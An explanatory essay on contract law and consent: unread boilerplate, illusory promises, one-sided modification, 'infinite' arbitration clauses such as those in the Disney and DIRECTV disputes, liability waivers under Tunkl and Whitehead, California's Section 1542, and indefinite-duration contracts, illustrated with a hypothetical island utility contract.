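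Lawrence Solum's *Contractual Communication* (2019), a response to Kar and Radin, calls their theory of contract important. In earlier work on legal texts, Solum distinguished interpretation, which is finding what a text communicates, from construction, which is deciding its legal effect. This distinction raises a difficulty for shared meaning analysis. A court that finds a term communicated nothing to the customer has only interpreted it, and must still decide its legal effect. Courts regularly enforce rules that the parties never communicated, including the warranty rules that John and Sally have never heard of. Kar and Radin therefore need a further reason for refusing to enforce uncommunicated boilerplate. The best available reason is Kim's, that background rules come from public bodies, whereas boilerplate comes from one of the parties.

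### From permission to promise

Unread terms could bind someone legally even if they did nothing that would bind them morally. Barnett allows for this, since he assigns keeping promises to private ethics and enforcing contracts to public justice. The philosophers' conditions on valid consent are about giving permission, and it isn't obvious that they also apply to taking on a duty.

Millum and Bromwich require successful communication for permission, and a promise requires it too. If Barnett means "any favour of the sort friends ask for" and his friend hears "anything at all", then by the reasoning that applied to Vincent and the needle, Barnett has promised only the ordinary favours, because those are all that both of them understood the promise to cover.

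It is harder to say how much a promisor must know about what the promise will involve. People can usually withdraw permission but can't cancel a promise on their own, which is a reason to expect them to understand more before promising. But someone who promises to do whatever is written on a paper in an envelope can read it before doing anything. If the task is dreadful, they can refuse, and a court will normally make them pay money at most. A patient who permits an unknown procedure may find out what it was only on waking up, which is a reason to expect more understanding from the patient.

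I think that last difference is what makes the sealed envelope so persuasive, and it is missing from most small print.

An arbitration clause takes effect without the customer doing anything, so the customer never has a chance to look at it and refuse. Kim calls such terms "sword" provisions because they cut back customers' rights or impose extra obligations, and she would require specific agreement to them. She would require only notice for "shield" provisions, which protect the company's own property, such as a hotel's ban on smoking. A sword provision that removes a right works much like a permission, so the conditions on permission apply to it more directly than its place in a contract suggests.

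*A Consent Theory of Contract* (Barnett, 1986) describes contract law as part of a system for transferring rights, in which consent separates valid transfers from invalid ones. So a customer who transfers a right to a company is doing something closer to letting a surgeon operate than to offering a friend a favour. Barnett can reply that people need to be able to tell who holds which rights, and that an outward sign of agreement is enough for that. This is a good reason for courts to rely on outward signs, but it doesn't show that the customer understood enough to have no complaint.

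Dougherty's Absolute Position Principle applies only partly to promises. It concerns interference with someone's body or property, so it doesn't stop a friend from expecting a promised favour. But when a court enforces a promise by taking the promisor's money, it interferes with their property. A recipient who knew that the promisor was in no position to make an open-ended commitment would then find it hard to justify collecting the money.

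### Who wrote the envelope

The person who promises to do whatever is in the envelope knows that they are making a promise, who will benefit from it, and that they don't know what it requires. They also know that the paper is already written, so nobody can make the task worse in response to their promise. They have no direct knowledge of how bad the task could be, but Dougherty's standard for accepting a risk requires at least a rough idea. They can get that only from what they know about the writer.

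A close friend is the easiest case. The promisor has years of evidence about what the friend wants and how much the friend cares about the promisor. The friend also knows what the promisor can afford and would hate to do, and can release them from the promise if the request turns out to be harder than either expected. Barnett's choice of his dearest friend therefore makes the example much more convincing.

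A borrower who has never met anyone at a mortgage company can still predict some of its behaviour, because they have evidence they would lack about a stranger met on the street. They know that the company wants to be repaid with interest, that it has lent to thousands of other people, and that the law forbids some terms. Ben-Shahar points out that people often choose well by relying on advice, ratings and reputations. These can give a borrower a rough idea of the worst terms the papers are likely to contain. But the company has no particular reason to be lenient, so the borrower should expect terms that favour the company wherever the law and its competitors allow.

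The hardest case is one in which the promisor can't judge the writer's aims. Barnett's limit depends on expectations, and here the promisor has hardly any. It makes more sense to conclude that the promise covers very little than that the promisor must do whatever is written on the paper because no request is radically unexpected. The promisor had no idea how burdensome the task might be, and the writer had no reason to think otherwise. Such a promise could still bind if something other than trust in the writer limited the burden, such as a rule that the task must take less than an hour and put nobody in danger.

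The islanders don't know the company, but they know its main aim, which is to have them pay for water and power. They can ask how it has treated other customers. They know less about what it will want once it runs the only waterworks on the island. Barnett's friend had also finished writing before sealing the envelope, whereas the company can keep adding pages after the islanders have signed.

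## Can a contract let one party decide later what it requires?

American courts will enforce a contract that lets one party settle some details later, such as the price or how to do the work. They are much less willing to enforce one that lets that party decide whether to do anything at all. In cases between these two, judges look for a limit on the party's choice other than its own wishes, such as a market price or a standard of fair dealing.

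### How much the parties have to settle

*Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017) reproduces the basic rule from section 33 of the *Restatement (Second)*. The terms must be reasonably certain, meaning that a court can tell from them whether someone has broken the contract and what remedy to give. A contract can leave a term open and still pass this test, but the gap may show that the parties were still negotiating.

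Courts can fill a gap in a contract if they have a standard to apply. For example, when a contract for goods names no price but both parties meant to be bound, the buyer owes a reasonable price as of the time of delivery under section 2-305 of the Uniform Commercial Code, even if the parties had planned to agree on a price later.

New York's highest court refused to do the same for a shop lease in *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981). The tenant could renew for five years at a rent "to be agreed upon". The landlord asked for $900 a month, while the tenant's appraiser put the market rent at about $545. The court held that an agreement to agree on the rent bound neither party. This seems hard on the tenant, who could point to a market just as a buyer of goods can, but the parties could have avoided the problem by adding a line that named a formula or an outside standard,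 which the court would have enforced.

### Promises that leave the promisor free

Under section 2 of the *Restatement (Second)*, words count as a promise only if they justify the other person in thinking that the speaker has made a commitment. "I'll pay you if I feel like it" doesn't, so lawyers call it an illusory promise. An illusory promise can make the whole contract unenforceable, because a party who has committed to nothing has given nothing in exchange for the other side's promise.

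In *Strong v. Sheffield* (1895), Louisa Sheffield guaranteed her husband's debt to Benjamin Strong, who said he would hold the note until he wanted his money. He waited two years before asking for it. The court held that she owed him nothing, because he had never promised to wait and could have demanded payment the next day.

Judges often avoid this result by finding an unstated duty. The fashion designer Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon, gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to sell her endorsements in return for half the profits. She then endorsed products without him and argued that he had never promised to do any work. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), the court held that he had implicitly promised to make reasonable efforts, since otherwise she might have earned nothing from the deal.

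The Uniform Commercial Code takes a similar approach when a contract for goods gives one party a choice. A party with the power to set the price must set it in good faith, which means acting honestly and following reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. A party who decides other details of performance must act in good faith and stay within what is commercially reasonable.

The same duty applies to quantity. In *Feld v. Henry S. Levy & Sons* (1975), a bakery had agreed to sell a customer all the breadcrumbs it produced, at six cents a pound. It later dismantled its crumb-making oven and offered to start again for seven cents. The court rejected the bakery's argument that "all" the crumbs it produced could mean none. Either side could cancel on six months' notice, but until the contract ended, the bakery could stop production in good faith only if continuing would cause more than trivial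 losses.

The duty of good faith protects against this sort of opportunism better than it protects against poor judgement. A judge can compare a bakery's decision with what other bakeries do. That comparison is much harder when only one company does that kind of work, and a customer who doesn't understand the work may not suspect that anything is wrong.

### Changing the terms afterwards

A power to change the terms is more dangerous than a power to choose a price, because the party that holds it may be able to remove its own duties. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), customers accused the film-rental company of passing their rental choices to Facebook. Blockbuster tried to send the case to arbitration under its online terms, which let it change anything at any time, with or without notice. Nothing stopped it from applying a change to an existing dispute. The federal court in Texas held that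 Blockbuster's promise to arbitrate was illusory and refused to enforce the clause.

The Texas Supreme Court had upheld a more limited power in *In re Halliburton* (2002). Halliburton told its employees that anyone who kept working after a certain date accepted its arbitration programme. It could amend the programme, but not for disputes it already knew about, and could end it only for later disputes, after ten days' notice. James Myers, who sued over a demotion, therefore had to arbitrate. He had little more choice than Blockbuster's customers, since he could refuse the programme only by leaving his job, but Halliburton couldn't change the rules for his claim once it knew about it.

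The *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts* asks for more. Under section 3, which Weise reproduces in full, a business that wants to change its standard terms during an ongoing relationship must show that:

- the consumer had reasonable notice of the new term and a chance to review it;
- the consumer could reject it and carry on under the old term, and knew this;
- the consumer knew that carrying on without rejecting the new term would mean accepting it;
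- the consumer then agreed, or kept using the service after the time for rejecting had passed.

A line in the original contract warning that the terms may change isn't enough notice. The business may offer a right to leave instead of a right to keep the old terms, but only if leaving doesn't involve unreasonable cost, loss of value or personal burden.

Few people read notices, so someone who ignores an email and keeps using an app can end up accepting the change described in the email. Section 3 therefore also requires the business to propose the change in good faith. The change must be fair in view of circumstances that the parties didn't anticipate, and it can't undermine a promise that was part of the original bargain. For example, a gym that sold memberships by promising a pool couldn't remove the pool by sending an email that members didn't read.

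Under the Restatement, a business that uses an open-ended power under a consumer contract must similarly do so in good faith, and it can't disclaim that duty in the contract.

### Arbitration clauses without limits

A company can sometimes expand a contract without changing its wording. In 2012 Diana Mey joined her husband's AT&T Mobility account and agreed to arbitrate all disputes with the company and its "affiliates". Three years later, AT&T bought the television company DIRECTV. Mey sued DIRECTV in 2017 over telemarketing calls. DIRECTV relied on the arbitration clause in her phone contract, although she had never been a DIRECTV customer.

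Law professor David Horton uses this case in *Infinite Arbitration Clauses* (2020) to describe clauses that cover any subject, extend to companies that never signed, or continue after the contract ends. *The Case Against Infinite Arbitration Clauses* (2019), his piece on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, quotes Sprint's clause, which covered "ANY (we really mean ANY)" disagreement about Sprint's relationship with the customer. Companies have a strong reason to write such clauses because arbitration can stop customers from suing as a group.

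Horton (2025), in *Accidental Arbitration*, shows how unpredictable the results have been:

| Claim | Contract the company relied on | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Sheila Smith said a payday loan was illegal | An earlier loan from the same lender | Refused arbitration (2003) |
| Eve Wexler sued AT&T Corp. over automated calls | Her phone contract with its sister company | Refused arbitration (2016) |
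| Diana Mey sued DIRECTV over telemarketing calls | Her phone contract with AT&T Mobility | Ordered arbitration (2020) |
| Raheem Rice's estate sued Airbnb after a gunman killed him outside a rented house | Rice's own Airbnb account, which he hadn't used for that house | Let an arbitrator decide whether the claim belonged in arbitration (2022) |
| Kamille Smith accused Walmart of racial profiling while she shopped | Her terms as a Walmart delivery driver | Ordered arbitration (2023) |

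In the same year as Mey's case, another federal appeals court refused to enforce the same AT&T contract.

Judge Posner, who wrote the 2003 opinion, imagined one of the lender's employees picking Sheila Smith's pocket in her home twenty years after her last loan. Read literally, the clause would send even that claim to arbitration. The judge in Wexler's case reasoned much as Barnett does about the friend's sealed envelope. No reasonable person who ticks a box to get phone service would think they were agreeing to arbitrate every dispute they might ever have with the company. At most, they would mean to arbitrate disputes connected with the service.

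Judges on the other side rely on the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which the Supreme Court has said requires them to enforce arbitration agreements as written. Horton answers that the Act protects only agreements to arbitrate a controversy "arising out of" the contract or transaction, and a pickpocket's theft doesn't arise out of a loan. Congress modelled the Act on a New York law that covered any dispute between the parties, which suggests that Congress chose the narrower wording deliberately. If the Act doesn't apply, state courts can use their ordinary rules against unfair or unexpected terms.

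Horton's reading might also leave some sensible agreements without the Act's protection. For example, two neighbouring farmers might agree to arbitrate any dispute about straying cattle for the next ten years. Those disputes wouldn't arise out of another deal between them, so the Act might not protect the agreement, although state law still could. But the farmers know what kind of dispute they are agreeing to arbitrate and for how long, whereas Wexler's clause set no such limits. The better objection to infinite clauses is therefore that they have no limits a signer could have had in mind.

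In 2025 the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that Grubhub's arbitration clause didn't cover antitrust claims against the food-delivery company. But it left an arbitrator to decide whether similar claims against Uber and Postmates had to go to arbitration. Many companies add a "delegation clause", which lets the arbitrator decide what the arbitration clause covers. A limit on the arbitration clause helps customers less if they have to go to arbitration to argue that it applies.

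### The Disney case

The best-known dispute of this kind never produced a ruling. In October 2023, Kanokporn Tangsuan, a doctor with severe allergies to nuts and dairy, died after eating at a restaurant in Disney Springs, a shopping and dining complex at Disney's Florida resort. Her husband, Jeffrey Piccolo, sued the restaurant and Disney on behalf of her estate, alleging that the waiter had repeatedly assured her that the food was safe.

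Disney asked the court to send the claim to arbitration because Piccolo had accepted the terms of its streaming service, Disney+, when he signed up for a month's trial in 2019. Michigan Public's *Disney backtracks on request to toss wrongful death suit over Disney+ agreement* (2024) reports that Disney called it "immaterial" whether he had read them. Under the duty to read, Disney was right on that point. Disney also pointed out that he had accepted similar language when he bought park tickets online the month before the visit. The ticket purchase was more plausibly linked to a meal at the resort than the streaming subscription was.

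Piccolo's lawyers replied that nobody could read a streaming agreement as covering a death at a restaurant. They also argued that he couldn't have bound his wife's estate in 2019, because she was alive and no estate existed. The second argument would have applied however broadly Disney had written the clause.

After a public outcry, Disney withdrew its request in August 2024, before the hearing. It said the unusual circumstances called for a sensitive approach, but didn't concede that its argument was wrong. The withdrawal therefore helped Piccolo without protecting other subscribers. Piccolo permanently dropped the lawsuit in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Widower Drops Suit Over Food Allergy Death at Disney World* (2026).

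California responded to the case with a law that Horton helped to draft. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 82* (2025) limits the dispute terms in a consumer contract to the use, payment or provision of what that contract supplies. Business groups argued that federal arbitration law overrides it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee answered in *SB 82 (Umberg)* (2025) that the rule covers dispute terms of every kind and doesn't single out arbitration. In *California targets “infinite arbitration clauses” in consumer transactions*, Mahmood (2026) expects the main dispute to be whether federal law overrides the rule, and was still waiting for guidance from the appeal courts nine months after the law took effect.

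### The island's first clause

The islanders' first clause begins with the company's promise that it "will run the island's water and power". This is vague but probably certain enough to enforce. If the taps ran dry for a month, a judge could tell that the company had broken the contract and could award the cost of shipping in water. The contract doesn't mention a price, so a judge would have to set a reasonable one, perhaps by looking at similar islands.

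The company may use "whatever method it thinks best", but a court would expect it to choose in good faith. It couldn't pick a method that wastes water just to sell the islanders more. An honest but reckless choice would be harder to challenge, because nobody else may run machines like these and only the company's engineers could explain them to the judge.

The last few words, "and may change these terms", cause the most trouble because they would let the company, without notice, delete its promise to supply water. A court that followed *Harris* could find that the company had promised nothing. The islanders would be free of the contract, but they would have no right to water under it. The Restatement's approach would suit them better, because the original contract would stand and only the improper change would fail. The company couldn't meet the Restatement's requirements by telling unhappy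 islanders to cancel, since giving up the island's only water supply is plainly an unreasonable burden.

An enforceable version might read:

> The company will supply each household with at least 400 litres of drinking water a day, and with electricity for all but 20 hours a year, at the prices in Schedule A. It may use any method listed in Schedule B that stays within the safety limits given there. It may propose changes to these terms by sending every adult a plain explanation 90 days in advance. A change takes effect only if the islanders approve it by vote; otherwise the existing terms continue. No change applies to earlier events.

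The exact figures matter less than whether an outsider could measure them. An islander who doesn't know how the machines work could use a bucket and a clock to show that the company had broken this contract. The vote is a compromise, because the Restatement would let each consumer reject a change, which isn't workable when consumers share a water system. If the company invents a method that isn't in Schedule B, it must hold a vote on it before using it.

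## Can a person give up in advance the right to complain of harm?

A person who signs a liability waiver agrees in advance not to hold someone else responsible for harm. Gyms, ski resorts and riding stables routinely ask for waivers. Courts enforce many of them and reject others, and what the signer understood usually matters less than how essential the service was and how badly the provider behaved.

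### Accepting a risk, waiving a claim and settling one

In March 2017, Ty Whitehead signed a liability waiver before a group training ride for a charity bicycle event. On the ride, his front wheel dropped into a deep pothole in Oakland, California. He flipped over the front of the bicycle and suffered a serious brain injury. He sued the city for failing to keep the road safe, and the city relied on the waiver, which covered the owners of the roads as well as the organisers. The case reached the state's highest court as *Whitehead v. City of Oakland* (2025).

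By signing, Whitehead accepted the risks of the ride, "even those risks which are not reasonably foreseeable at this time", and agreed not to sue over anyone's negligence. Accepting a risk normally covers the dangers that belong to an activity, and California law recognises this acceptance even without a signed form. People who play a sport together generally can't sue one another over the ordinary carelessness that is part of the game, though they can sue over recklessness far outside it. A waiver of liability also covers carelessness that nobody considers part of the activity, such as neglecting a road.

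People sign a release after an injury. If the city had offered Whitehead money to drop his claim, he would have known that he was hurt and roughly how badly. Judges often call waivers "releases" too, but people who sign a waiver beforehand know much less about what they are giving up.

It is also unclear whether a waiver removes the provider's duty to take care, so that a careless provider no longer wrongs the signer, or removes only the signer's right to compensation. California's judges have compared waivers to the sporting cases, in which the duty never existed. In ethics, the second reading fits most waivers better. A gym member who signs a waiver hasn't agreed that the gym may leave its cables frayed. If one snaps, she can still complain and expect an apology, even if she can't expect compensation.

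### What courts refuse to excuse

Courts often read waivers narrowly. In a 1912 case about a telegraph company, the judges said they wouldn't read a printed limit on liability as covering a breach of the company's statutory duty if the words could reasonably mean anything else. The California Supreme Court recalled this case in Whitehead's case.

Clear wording isn't enough if people can't do without the service. Hugo Tunkl entered a research hospital in Los Angeles in 1956 and signed a form giving up any claim for its employees' negligence. He was in great pain, under sedation and probably unable to read. He later sued over his treatment by two doctors, but a jury found that he knew or should have known what the form meant. In *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), Justice Tobriner accepted that finding and still held the waiver invalid, because it affected the public interest.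 He listed six signs of such a waiver:

- The business is of a kind that governments commonly regulate.
- The service is important to the public, and some people can't do without it.
- The provider offers it to anyone who qualifies.
- The provider has much more bargaining power than the customer.
- The provider uses a standard form and doesn't let customers pay extra to keep their right to sue.
- The customer, or the customer's property, comes under the provider's control.

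A waiver can fail without having all six characteristics, but the hospital's had them all. Tobriner reasoned that a patient at the admissions desk can't bargain or go elsewhere, and so doesn't accept the risk voluntarily. California courts have since rejected waivers used by landlords, banks, repair garages and child-care providers. They have upheld waivers for gyms, skiing, skydiving and scuba diving, which people can do without.

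Whether a waiver holds also depends on how serious the fault was. Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with epilepsy, drowned in 2002 at a summer camp run by the city of Santa Barbara. Her mother had signed a waiver in very small type. The counsellor assigned to watch Katie had seen her have a mild seizure about an hour earlier, then looked away for no more than 15 seconds and lost sight of her in the pool. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the court held that the waiver couldn't excuse gross negligence, which means failing to take even slight care or falling extremely far below the ordinary standard. It didn't decide whether the city had been grossly negligent. Most American courts follow the same rule, though a handful have let waivers excuse gross negligence in motor racing.

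A waiver also can't excuse deliberate harm. A Vermont company hired VanLaw to make the barbecue sauce that it sold to the supermarket chain Trader Joe's, under a contract that excluded claims for lost profits. The company later accused VanLaw of secretly promising to copy the sauce and sell it to the chain directly. VanLaw argued that the contract limited what it might owe but didn't excuse it completely. In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (2025), Justice Liu held that a limit on damages for wilful injury is as invalid as a full waiver, because the legislature hadn't meant to let people negotiate a price for harming each other on purpose. Companies can still limit what they owe for merely breaking a contract.

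A week later, the same court ruled that Whitehead's waiver couldn't excuse the city from a statutory duty to keep public roads safe. It left open whether this applies to every statutory duty. Justice Kruger, who agreed with the result, cited a rule that people may give up the benefit of a law made solely for them, but not of one made for a public reason. The city could still raise the separate defence that Whitehead had accepted the risk of potholes simply by cycling.

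According to *Assumption of Risk in Consumer Contracts and the Distraction of Unconscionability*, courts now tend to enforce a waiver unless it is unconscionable, which requires a very high degree of unfairness. Boyack, in *The Shape of Consumer Contracts*, cites a study of North Carolina cases in which claims of unconscionability succeeded only 3.37% of the time. She would give no effect to standard terms that only take away customers' ordinary legal rights, including the right to sue for injury. Preston (2015), in *Please Note*, writes that people who admit to having read a contract have no hope of persuading a court to consider whether it is unconscionable. Reading a waiver may therefore leave a customer worse off.

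British law relies more on the type of harm. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 and, for consumers, the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't exclude or limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can exclude liability for other losses, such as a ruined coat, only if the term is reasonable or, in a consumer contract, fair. Under both Acts, agreeing to such a term doesn't by itself show that someone accepted the risk. The British rule would protect an injured gym member who would probably lose in California, without requiring judges to decide how essential gyms are. But it also stops an experienced climber from giving up her right to sue in exchange for a cheaper guide, even if she fully understands the trade.

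### Claims nobody has discovered

Under *Section 1542* of the California Civil Code (2022), a general release signed to settle a dispute doesn't cover claims that the signer didn't know or suspect they had, if knowing about them would have materially affected the settlement. If a driver settles with another driver's insurer over a dented bumper, then learns that the crash also cracked one of her vertebrae, she may still be able to claim for the injury, even though she released all claims.

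The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, connects this rule with a dispute over chests of indigo that the people signing a release hadn't known existed. The American law reformer David Dudley Field included the rule in his model code, and California adopted it in 1872.

Many other states enforce releases of unknown claims. National Law Review's *Think Your Creditor Release is Ironclad?* (2016) points out that the finality they provide often makes settlement possible. An insurer will pay less if the driver can reopen the case whenever she discovers something new. Stimmel Law's *California Releases and Civil Code Section 1542* notes that it is also hard to prove what a signer knew.

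Californians can waive the protection of Civil Code Section 1542. According to Cooley's *California Legislature Amends Required Civil Code Section 1542 Language* (2019), the agreement must quote the section, and the parties must acknowledge that they are giving up its benefits. Nossaman's *Catching a Waiver* describes this as general practice in settlements. *Please Release Me, Let Me Go!* (2009) warns that lawyers and clients who paste in the wording "like automatons" are inviting disaster. In class actions, most members never negotiate the settlement that ends their claims. Foley & Lardner's *Utilizing California Civil Code Section 1542 Waivers in Class Action Settlement Agreements* reports that judges increasingly worry about the waivers in these cases.

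In one sense, a person can knowingly give up something they don't know they have. Clarissa Wood, who sold her uncut diamond for a dollar, knew she didn't know what it was. The driver can likewise know that she is giving up every claim arising from the crash, including any she hasn't discovered. She can't weigh a claim she has never heard of, but a doctor may be able to tell her how often hidden injuries turn up after a crash like hers. That would give her a rough idea of the stakes, which Dougherty requires of people who accept a risk they don't understand.

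It matters more whether the other side knows. If neither the driver nor the insurer knows about the cracked vertebra, both are taking a risk, and the settlement can reflect that. If the insurer's doctor saw the crack on a scan and kept quiet, the driver is like Miguel, whose oncologist hid a known risk from him, and her signature shouldn't bind her.

Section 1542 doesn't separate claims that neither side knew about from claims that the other side was hiding, because it depends only on what the signer knew or suspected. Someone who waives it loses its protection in both cases and may have to prove fraud instead. A better rule would let people give up the first kind of claim but never the second. It can be hard to prove what an insurer knew, but insurers keep records, while a driver's private suspicions may not be recorded anywhere.

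### Liberty, access and the price of care

One argument for enforcing waivers is that adults should be free to decide which risks to run and what to accept in return. Tobriner agreed that public policy doesn't oppose private, voluntary deals of this kind. The argument is strong for a skydiver who could easily choose not to jump, but much weaker for Tunkl.

Supporters of waivers also say that risky activities would disappear without them. In the Santa Barbara case, the stock-car racing body NASCAR and several fitness companies predicted disaster if courts refused to enforce waivers covering gross negligence. The California Supreme Court checked this against states with stricter rules. Virginia had refused since 1890 to enforce any advance waiver of liability for injury, and New York had banned them at gyms, pools and other paid recreation since 1976. In 2007 the gym chain Bally had seven clubs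 in Virginia and 36 in New York. The court's librarians also looked for camps for children with developmental disabilities. They found about one camp for every 16,500 children with a mental disability in Virginia, and one for every 18,000 in California.

These counts make it hard to believe that the camps would vanish without enforceable waivers, though they can't show whether Virginia would have had more or cheaper camps if it had enforced them. The defendants admitted that they had found no empirical support for their predictions. California's counties and cities argued in CSAC (2025), a brief in Whitehead's case, that enforcing his waiver would protect long-distance cycling events. The court again noted that nobody had offered evidence of this kind of harm.

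The argument about prices depends on what customers can see. Suppose a precaution costs a provider 10 per customer and prevents a 1% chance that the customer will lose 5,000. It saves 50 on average, so it is well worth taking. But the provider may not take it:

| | Cost to the provider of taking the precaution | Cost to the provider of skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| No waiver | 10 | 50 in compensation, on average |
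| Waiver, and customers can't observe care | 10 | Nothing |
| Waiver, and customers can observe care | 10 | Up to 50, because customers will pay that much less |

The provider takes the precaution if there is no waiver, or if customers can see when it is missing, as they can when a climbing gym has no mats. But they can't easily see whether anyone has inspected the ropes, so a gym with a waiver can save 10 by skipping the inspection. Even if competition forces the gym to pass on the whole saving, the customer is 40 worse off, because she pays 10 less but bears an average loss of 50.

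A careful gym could show customers that it is safe by not using a waiver, since accepting liability costs little if accidents are rare. But the missing waiver would attract customers only if they noticed it, and hardly anyone reads the terms.

Another problem with the argument about prices is that a provider is negligent only if it fails to take reasonable care, for example by skipping a precaution that costs 10 and saves 50. A provider that takes every sensible precaution already owes nothing in negligence for the accidents that still happen, so the waiver mainly saves it the cost of fighting weak lawsuits and sometimes losing them by mistake. Those savings are real, but customers lose their strong claims too. They lose most when a waiver covers gross negligence, because the provider then has little reason to take even minimal care, as the National Sea Grant Law Center's *City's Liability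 Waiver Invalid* points out.

Customers who can see exactly how careful a provider is may still choose too little care if other people pay for the harm. If public insurance covers 4,500 of a 5,000 loss, a customer with a 1% chance of that loss bears only 5 on average. She won't pay 10 to prevent it, although skipping the precaution costs her and the taxpayers an average of 50 in total. Her freedom to take risks doesn't justify this, because the taxpayers didn't agree to the contract.

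### Waiving a right and losing it

In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished waiving a right from relinquishing it. A landowner who lets walkers cross her field this afternoon waives her right to keep them out, but she can refuse them tomorrow. If she gives the field away, she no longer has that right. Feinberg used the distinction to argue that an inalienable right to life needn't rule out voluntary euthanasia, because a person who can't relinquish the right can still waive it on a particular occasion.

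Whitehead's form was closer to waiving his rights than to relinquishing them. It covered one event and the training for it. He could have gone home instead of setting off, and he kept his usual rights against the city on all his other rides. If he had given up all claims over anything the city might ever do to him, he would have come much closer to relinquishing his rights. The extreme case of relinquishing them is a contract to become a slave.

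Someone who waives a right for an afternoon needs to foresee much less than someone who gives it up for good, and can learn from a near miss before signing again. But even a short waiver can have permanent effects. After Whitehead hit the pothole, he couldn't regain his claim by withdrawing his agreement, even though he would live with the injury long after the ride.

### The island's second clause

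In the second clause, the islanders give up all claims against the company for harm, known or unknown. A California court would refuse to enforce most of it. Water and power are necessities that governments commonly regulate, the company serves everyone on the island, and its machines control the water supply. The islanders may have had some bargaining power if other companies wanted the work, but a waiver doesn't have to show all six signs to fail Tobriner's test. The company would remain liable for ordinary carelessness as well as for gross negligence, deliberate harm and breaches of drinking-water safety laws. A British court would not apply the clause to death or injury, but it might let the company exclude liability for food that spoils in a power cut, if the exclusion was fair.

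The clause could also act as a release. Suppose the company drilled a test well a year before the contract and let diesel leak into the island's spring. If the islanders didn't know, section 1542 would preserve their claim. On Cooley's account, the words "known or unknown" wouldn't remove that protection, because the clause neither quotes the section nor has the islanders acknowledge that they are giving up its benefits. If the company knew about the leak and hid it, the islanders' consent would also be ethically invalid.

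If a court enforced the clause, the company would have little reason to be careful, because the islanders can't tell whether an engineer has replaced a worn seal. With the figures above, the company could save 4,000 by skipping a precaution worth 20,000 to the island's 400 adults.

The islanders could reasonably give up something smaller. For example, a hotel owner might agree not to claim for bookings lost in power cuts of less than a day, in return for cheaper electricity. She knows roughly what she could lose and can buy a generator. The islanders could also settle their claims over a particular accident once both sides had investigated it.

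Even without the clause, the islanders might struggle to prove carelessness, because only the company understands its machines. A term that made the company pay for any illness caused by its water, whether or not it had been careless, would protect them better, because a doctor and a laboratory might be able to trace an illness to the water without understanding the machines.

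## Can a person bind themselves for ever?

A contract with no end date rarely lasts for ever. Many courts let either party end it by giving reasonable notice, and enforce permanent duties only when the wording is plain. They generally won't order someone to do personal work, even for a single season. Philosophers have argued mostly about the extreme case of selling oneself into slavery, but their reasons are also relevant to ordinary contracts that run for decades.

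### When "indefinitely" means "until someone leaves"

In 2013 the architect Zaha Hadid licensed her name to her own firm for 6% of its income, including income from work that didn't use the name. The licence was to "continue indefinitely". Hadid could end it on three months' notice, but nothing in it gave the firm the same right. She died in 2016, and a charitable foundation took her place as licensor. The firm later tried to end the licence on a year's notice, but the High Court held in *Zaha Hadid Limited v The Zaha Hadid Foundation* (2024) that it had no right to.

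The Court of Appeal disagreed in February 2026. Cooley's *‘Indefinitely’ or ‘Perpetually’* explains the court's reasoning. A court first asks whether the parties meant the contract to be permanent, and "indefinitely" usually means only that nobody has fixed the end. If the contract isn't permanent, either side can end it on reasonable notice. The length of notice depends on the circumstances when a party gives it, so the firm might have needed to give far more in the early years than later. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Legal 500's *Termination Rights In Indefinite Contracts* (2026).

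The second step is weaker than the first. The foundation could end the licence at any time, so the contract could have been temporary even if the firm had no right to end it. The court gave a better reason when it remarked that businesses don't usually intend to bind each other permanently.

In an older English case, a waterworks company agreed in 1929 to give a hospital 5,000 gallons of water a day free "at all times hereafter". By the 1970s, the agreement's fixed price for extra water was about a twentieth of the going rate. The trial judge thought the quoted words meant for ever, but the Court of Appeal read them as meaning for as long as the agreement lasted, and let the company end it on reasonable notice.

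American courts often reach similar results. In 1978, Victor Jespersen became the only Chicago distributor for a maker of car trim. Their contract was to continue "indefinitely" and listed reasons for which the maker could end it, such as late payment. 3M bought the maker and ended the contract in 1991 as part of a reorganisation. In *Jespersen v. 3M* (1998), the Illinois Supreme Court allowed this, partly because the contract's wording was that the maker "may" end it for the listed reasons, without ruling out others. Two dissenting judges accepted that commerce needs flexibility, but didn't think this excused a company from the terms it had signed.

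The Illinois Appellate Court (2014) held that either party could leave a contract even though it said they could end it only by mutual agreement. But Masuda Funai's *Contract With One-Sided Termination Enforced* (2015) describes a federal case that enforced a contract that gave only one party the right to leave.

Jurisdictions disagree more sharply about contracts that the parties plainly meant to last for ever. French law forbids them and gives each party a right to leave on reasonable notice, as Ostendorf (2025) explains in *The Term of a Contract*. Swiss law treats an excessively long contract as an unacceptable surrender of freedom, even between businesses. By contrast, *“Indefinite” does not mean “forever”* (2026), by the English law firm Lewis Silkin, suggests that clients who want a permanent contract write "in perpetuity" and rule out any implied right to leave. New York courts will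 enforce permanent duties if the contract states them "expressly and unequivocally", according to a ruling quoted in LegalSifter's *Contract Concepts*.

Quebec's law also allows permanent contracts, at least between businesses. The pharmacy chain Uniprix had a five-year contract with a group of pharmacists that renewed automatically unless the pharmacists objected, and Uniprix had no right to object. After two renewals it tried to leave, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against it by six votes to three. York University's *Uniprix inc. v. Gestion Gosselin et Bérubé inc* (2017) notes that the court left open whether the result would be the same for duties that restrict an individual's freedom. There is good reason to treat individuals differently, because a company can replace managers who tire of a contract, while a person could be bound for the rest of their life.

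### Work that courts won't order

Courts in England and America have long refused to order people to perform personal services, at first because they worried about supervising the work. In *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Wolf* (1981), New York's highest court recalled a nineteenth-century judge who doubted that anyone at his court knew enough about Italian opera to tell whether an unwilling singer was performing properly. After the Civil War, American judges added a second reason, the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery and involuntary servitude.

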